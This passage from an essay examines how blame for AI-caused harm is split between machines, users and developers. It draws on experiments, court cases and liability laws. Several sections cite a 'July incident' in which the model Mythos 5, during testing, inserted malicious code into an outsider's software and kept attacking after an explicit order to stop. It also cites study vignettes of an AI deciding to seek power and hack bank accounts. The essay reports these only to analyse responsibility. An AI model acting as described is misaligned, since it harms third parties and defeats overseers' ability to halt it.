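In the second study, 163 people rated each party's fault separately, so they could blame the AI more without blaming anyone else less. Some read about an ordinary program, such as one that decided who would be vaccinated first. Others read about the same program with a human biography, which described it as a tall man of 30 who had a dog and liked hiking and *Star Wars*. The biography raised the AI's fault rating by about two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale. The other parties' ratings did not fall significantly and tended to rise slightly.

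In the third study, Joo told 101 people what each party had done and again asked them to divide 100% of the blame. A video company's AI had shown violent clips to a three-year-old. When Joo named the AI Tony and said it could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar, people gave it a larger share of the blame and the company a smaller one. Each share changed by about a third of a standard deviation, and both differences were only just statistically significant on a test that looked only for a change in the predicted direction. People still blamed the company more than they blamed Tony.

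When people can rate everyone freely, they mostly seem to add blame on the machine to the blame on the company. When they have to divide a fixed amount, some of the blame shifts from the company to the machine. Free ratings are probably closer to how people talk about an accident, since they can be angry with a company and its software at the same time. But some institutions require blame to add up to 100%. In many American lawsuits, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and these percentages can determine how much each party pays. Whether the jury can assign a share to the machine may therefore matter a good deal.

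Blame can also shift between people and machines when participants don't have to divide a fixed total. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 people, using stories in which a human and a machine each contributed independently to a harm. People mainly blamed whichever had broken a rule, human or machine. In the third study, more blame for either one also meant less for the other. A doctor might therefore be blamed less because of a diagnostic program's mistake, and the program might likewise be blamed less because of hers.

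People sometimes blame the human more than the machine. Researchers asked almost 5,000 people about accidents in which a driver and a semi-autonomous car had both made mistakes. Respondents put more of the blame on the driver, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*.

### Users, developers and hacked bank accounts

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants stories in which somebody loses money because a human and an AI between them have hacked bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the average ratings from two of the five studies, in which each story had a final sample of 52 to 82 people.

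| Story | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells an AI to make money by hacking accounts, and it does. | 87 | 47 |
| A user tells an AI to make money, and it decides to hack accounts. | 50 | 74 |
| After talking to a user, an AI decides to seek power and hacks accounts to get money. | 49 | 73 |
| An AI tells a human to make money by hacking accounts, and the human does. | 87 | 57 |
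| An AI tells a human to make money, and the human decides to hack accounts. | 94 | 26 |

The user's blame falls from 87 to 50 when the hacking is the AI's idea. The second user did not ask for a crime, so this drop is not shielding. If anything, 50 seems high for someone who only wanted the AI to make money. The user in the third story did even less and received almost the same rating.

The second and fifth stories are more revealing because the human and the AI swap roles between them. People blamed the human more for the same contribution. The agent that decides to hack the accounts gets a blame score of 74 if it is an AI and 94 if it is a human. The agent that merely asks for money gets 26 if it is an AI and 50 if it is a human.

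Carro and Lagnado then added the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the company had skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger. Blame on the AI stayed about the same, but blame on the user fell significantly, even though this user had also left the AI unsupervised. The developer received about as much blame for skipping the tests as for running them and ignoring the results.

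*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024) similarly reports that, in cases involving self-driving cars and robot soldiers, people redirected blame towards others as the human driver or soldier became less involved in the harm. *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), which combines the results of earlier experiments, concludes that ordinary opinion is close to the view that people causally behind an AI's action can be blameworthy even if they did not intend it.

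One of Carro and Lagnado's results gives the critics more reason to worry. They retold the second story with the AI divided into two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a software tool that carried it out. The user did the same thing as before, but the user's average blame fell from 50 to 28. Participants could blame everyone as much as they liked, so blaming a second machine did not require them to blame the user less. They seem to have felt that less blame was left for the user once there were two machines to consider. Carro and Lagnado did not test whether the same happens to developers. If it does, a company could look less guilty by describing its product as a collection of separate components.

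All these experiments measured first impressions of short invented or adapted stories, and the participants had nothing at stake. People who had spent years hearing companies describe their products as moral agents might react differently. Still, there is little sign so far that people stop blaming a company or a user when they can also blame a machine. The more likely danger is that they blame the company or user somewhat less.

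### People who judge themselves

People who use a machine have a motive to blame it. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, tested for this in three studies with 1,259 participants. In the first, 391 Americans imagined that a Tesla in its "Assertive" driving mode had hit a pedestrian. Some imagined that they had chosen the mode themselves, and others that a person called Alex had. On a scale from −50 (worst) to 50 (best), the first group rated themselves −32.6 on average, and the second rated Alex −36.0. Participants rated the car's ability to sense and decide at 3.9 out of 7 when they were the owner and 3.5 when Alex was.

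These differences are small, and the second rating measures how capable the car seemed, which Dong and Bocian used as a stand-in for responsibility.

The second study, with 587 people, changed what the machine had done. Somebody dividing $10 with a stranger kept $8 after asking Delphi, an AI program that gives moral advice. When Delphi had called this split ethical, people who imagined making the choice themselves gave an average rating of −11.6, while those who judged somebody else gave −20.8. When Delphi had called it unethical, the pattern reversed, with averages of −18.2 for themselves and −12.9 for the other person.

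Delphi's approval therefore seemed to excuse people in their own eyes, but it made them judge someone else who had followed the same advice more harshly. Dong and Bocian conclude that people assign responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for others'. The study supports this only indirectly, since participants didn't rate Delphi's responsibility. They may have found the advice more persuasive when they imagined receiving it. In the third study, participants judged a man or a woman who had kept the $8. Participants of the same sex as that person were kinder only when Delphi had approved, and this effect was also small.

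The finding helps predict who will blame a machine. This bias gives a jury no reason to accept the excuse that the software was at fault, because the jury is judging other people's conduct. But a company judging its own conduct may sincerely believe that excuse, as the hospital leaders at Stanford may have when they mentioned their algorithms. The bias is a good reason not to let companies investigate themselves, whatever one thinks about the moral agency of machines.

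### The nearest human

A company can also escape blame when people refuse to blame the machine. In what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the company as a car's crumple zone protects its passengers.

Elish reached this idea partly through the history of aviation. Data & Society's *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, which she wrote with Tim Hwang, traces how Americans dealt with autopilot and cruise control. People were still held responsible even as machines took over more of their work. Elish and Hwang therefore thought driverless cars were unlikely to cause a legal crisis, since courts would probably find a human to hold responsible, though possibly the wrong one.

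The aftermath of Elaine Herzberg's death in Arizona is a partial example. Uber was testing the self-driving car that hit her, with a safety operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the operator had been looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had supervised its operators badly and had not designed its software to expect people to cross the road outside a crossing. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and received three years' probation.

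The safety driver deserved some of the blame, because watching the road was her job and she could have braked. But Uber had given one person the dull task of supervising a machine that usually needed no help, and only she faced a criminal charge. This could happen without anyone calling the car a moral agent. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, which shows that an organisation can avoid punishment and still have to pay compensation.

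### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known attempt to hold a machine responsible for what it said in a legal dispute involved a few hundred dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and later one back, paying $1,630.36 in all, and applied well before the deadline. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that explained this.

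In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot had told a customer, though an employee had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words". The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline's argument was broader than Rivers's phrase "separate legal entity" suggests, since it would also have covered a human employee who gave a customer the wrong information.

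Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it had negligently given misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had shown all of this. He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether a customer got information from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Customers also did not have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

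The decision shows that Air Canada had little room to blame its chatbot, even without any special law about AI. The important question was whether the airline had taken reasonable care, so Rivers did not have to ask whether the chatbot understood anything. Air Canada could easily have tested what its chatbot told people about bereavement fares, but if an agent harms a stranger in a way that its owner took every reasonable care to prevent, a negligence claim against the owner fails. The ruling also comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and does not bind other courts.

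### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule was introduced by AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. Maggy Krell, the state assembly member who introduced the bill, called it a guardrail that would hold up as the technology evolves, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

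The law removes only one defence. Defendants may still present evidence about causation and about what they could have foreseen, and may argue that another "person or entity" was partly at fault. The victim still has to prove that the defendant is liable under some existing rule, such as California's general duty to take ordinary care.

Suppose the maintainer in the July incident had accepted the malicious code, lost valuable data and sued Anthropic in California. Under AB 316, Anthropic could not have defended itself by saying that Mythos 5 acted on its own. It could have argued that AISI was largely at fault for leaving the internet connection open and switching off the filters, and perhaps that nobody could have foreseen such an attack. The second argument would be much weaker now that Anthropic and AISI have published their findings. AB 316 thus deals with scapegoating but not with a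 real responsibility gap, since the victim of a truly unforeseeable harm may still get nothing.

Because a defendant may blame another "person or entity", it also matters whether machines are legal persons. In California, each defendant pays only its own share of the compensation for a victim's pain and suffering. If a jury set this at $1 million and put 70% of the fault on the developer and 30% on a careless user, the developer would pay $700,000. If AI systems were legal persons in the state and the jury put the 30% on the AI instead, the developer would still owe only $700,000, and the victim would lose the rest unless the AI had money of its own. AB 316 might prevent this, but the developer's lawyers would argue that the AI was another person. Joo's participants, who had to divide 100%, show how a jury might give the AI a share.

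### Electronic persons

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for artificial intelligence. Idaho passed a law against it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. These laws also cover things other than AI. Utah's includes animals, plants, land, bodies of water and the weather, and is partly a response to campaigns for legal rights for rivers and other natural things.

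Such a law stops a company from naming its software as the party that should pay. It does not specify who should pay instead or affect whether a machine can do wrong. A legal person is anything the law allows to hold its own rights and duties, so a company can be one. Legislators could make a company a legal person without deciding whether it was a moral agent, and they can also deny legal personhood to a moral agent.

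The European Parliament considered the opposite course. In February 2017, it asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to examine several ways of dealing with damage by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Another option was to eventually make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they caused.

In 2018, more than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea. Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, had already warned in 2017 that people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from the consequences of their own conduct, and that victims might have no effective remedy against the machine. For example, a manufacturer could give each delivery robot a fund of €50,000. If a robot caused an injury that cost €400,000 and the law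 let the victim sue only the robot, the manufacturer would keep its profits and the victim would be €350,000 short.

The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality. The EU turned instead to the liability of people and companies. In 2024 it adopted a new product liability directive that treats software as a product. The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for victims to prove their case, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents. Part of the debate is about who should be responsible for harm during testing, before a product is on the market, as in the July incident.

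### Liability for unintended actions

Some members of the US Congress want to go further than California with two proposals, neither of which is law. In October 2026, the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan introduced the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. In early December, two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count it among the most comprehensive AI bills so far.

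Under AB 316, a developer cannot use the machine's autonomy as a defence, but the victim still needs another reason to hold the developer liable. The SAFE AI Act would supply one. Nobody at Anthropic or AISI wanted Mythos 5 to attack an outsider, but under the draft Act that lack of intent would not protect Anthropic.

This would make the developer liable, whereas List proposes strict liability for owners and operators. Both approaches determine who pays, but not who deserves blame. Holding the developer liable is sensible when the cause lies in a model's training, which the user can neither see nor change, but it is less obviously fair when a user has switched off the developer's safeguards. If the final law made the developer pay for everything, careless users could avoid responsibility by blaming the developer instead of the machine.

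### Legal duties without legal rights

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars, makes the best recent case for giving machines legal duties even if people will pay for the harm anyway. AI agents can increasingly do things that would be illegal if a person did them. A human subordinate may refuse an official's order to commit a crime, which is an important check on the abuse of power. An agent that obeyed every order would remove that check. O'Keefe and his colleagues therefore want developers to build agents that refuse to break important laws, above all in government and other high-stakes settings, and they want the law to impose duties directly on the agents. Current models can read and interpret ordinary legal language, so engineers would not have to translate every statute into code.

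The July incident shows one advantage of this. AISI had not told Mythos 5 to leave outsiders alone, but computer crime laws already forbid people to insert malicious code into other people's software. An agent with a duty to obey such laws would have had a standard to follow when its instructions did not cover the case. It might not have followed that standard, since Mythos 5 sometimes continued its attack even after an explicit order to stop.

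O'Keefe and his colleagues separate legal duties from legal rights, which answers much of the worry that holding machines responsible would shield people. The electronic person was dangerous because it might have become the only party a victim could sue, with only a small fund of its own. An agent that has duties but owns nothing cannot take over anybody's debts. If the law only forbids the agent from doing certain things, its developer and user remain as liable as before.

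Giving a machine a legal duty could make people more liable. When a courier at work carelessly rides into a pedestrian, the employer normally has to pay, even if it chose and trained the courier well. The pedestrian only has to prove that the courier was careless. When a delivery robot hits a pedestrian, there is no careless employee, so the pedestrian generally has to prove that the company was careless or that the robot was defective. If the law gave the robot the courier's duty of care and treated the company as its employer, the company would have to pay for the robot's failures as it would for a courier's.

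Legislators could protect the pedestrian more simply by making the company strictly liable for every injury its robots cause. The company would then have to pay even if the pedestrian had jumped out in front of the robot and no courier could have stopped in time. Under the employer's rule it would not have to pay in that case, because the robot would have broken no duty. Someone who thinks companies should pay only when something was done badly has a reason to prefer the employer's rule.

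Under that rule the company would still pay, and the court would need a standard for the robot's conduct, but the robot would not have to deserve blame. The court could compare what the robot did with what a careful courier would have done, without asking whether the robot felt or understood anything. This is close to what Floridi and Sanders wanted, since the court would judge the machine's action before deciding whether any human was at fault.
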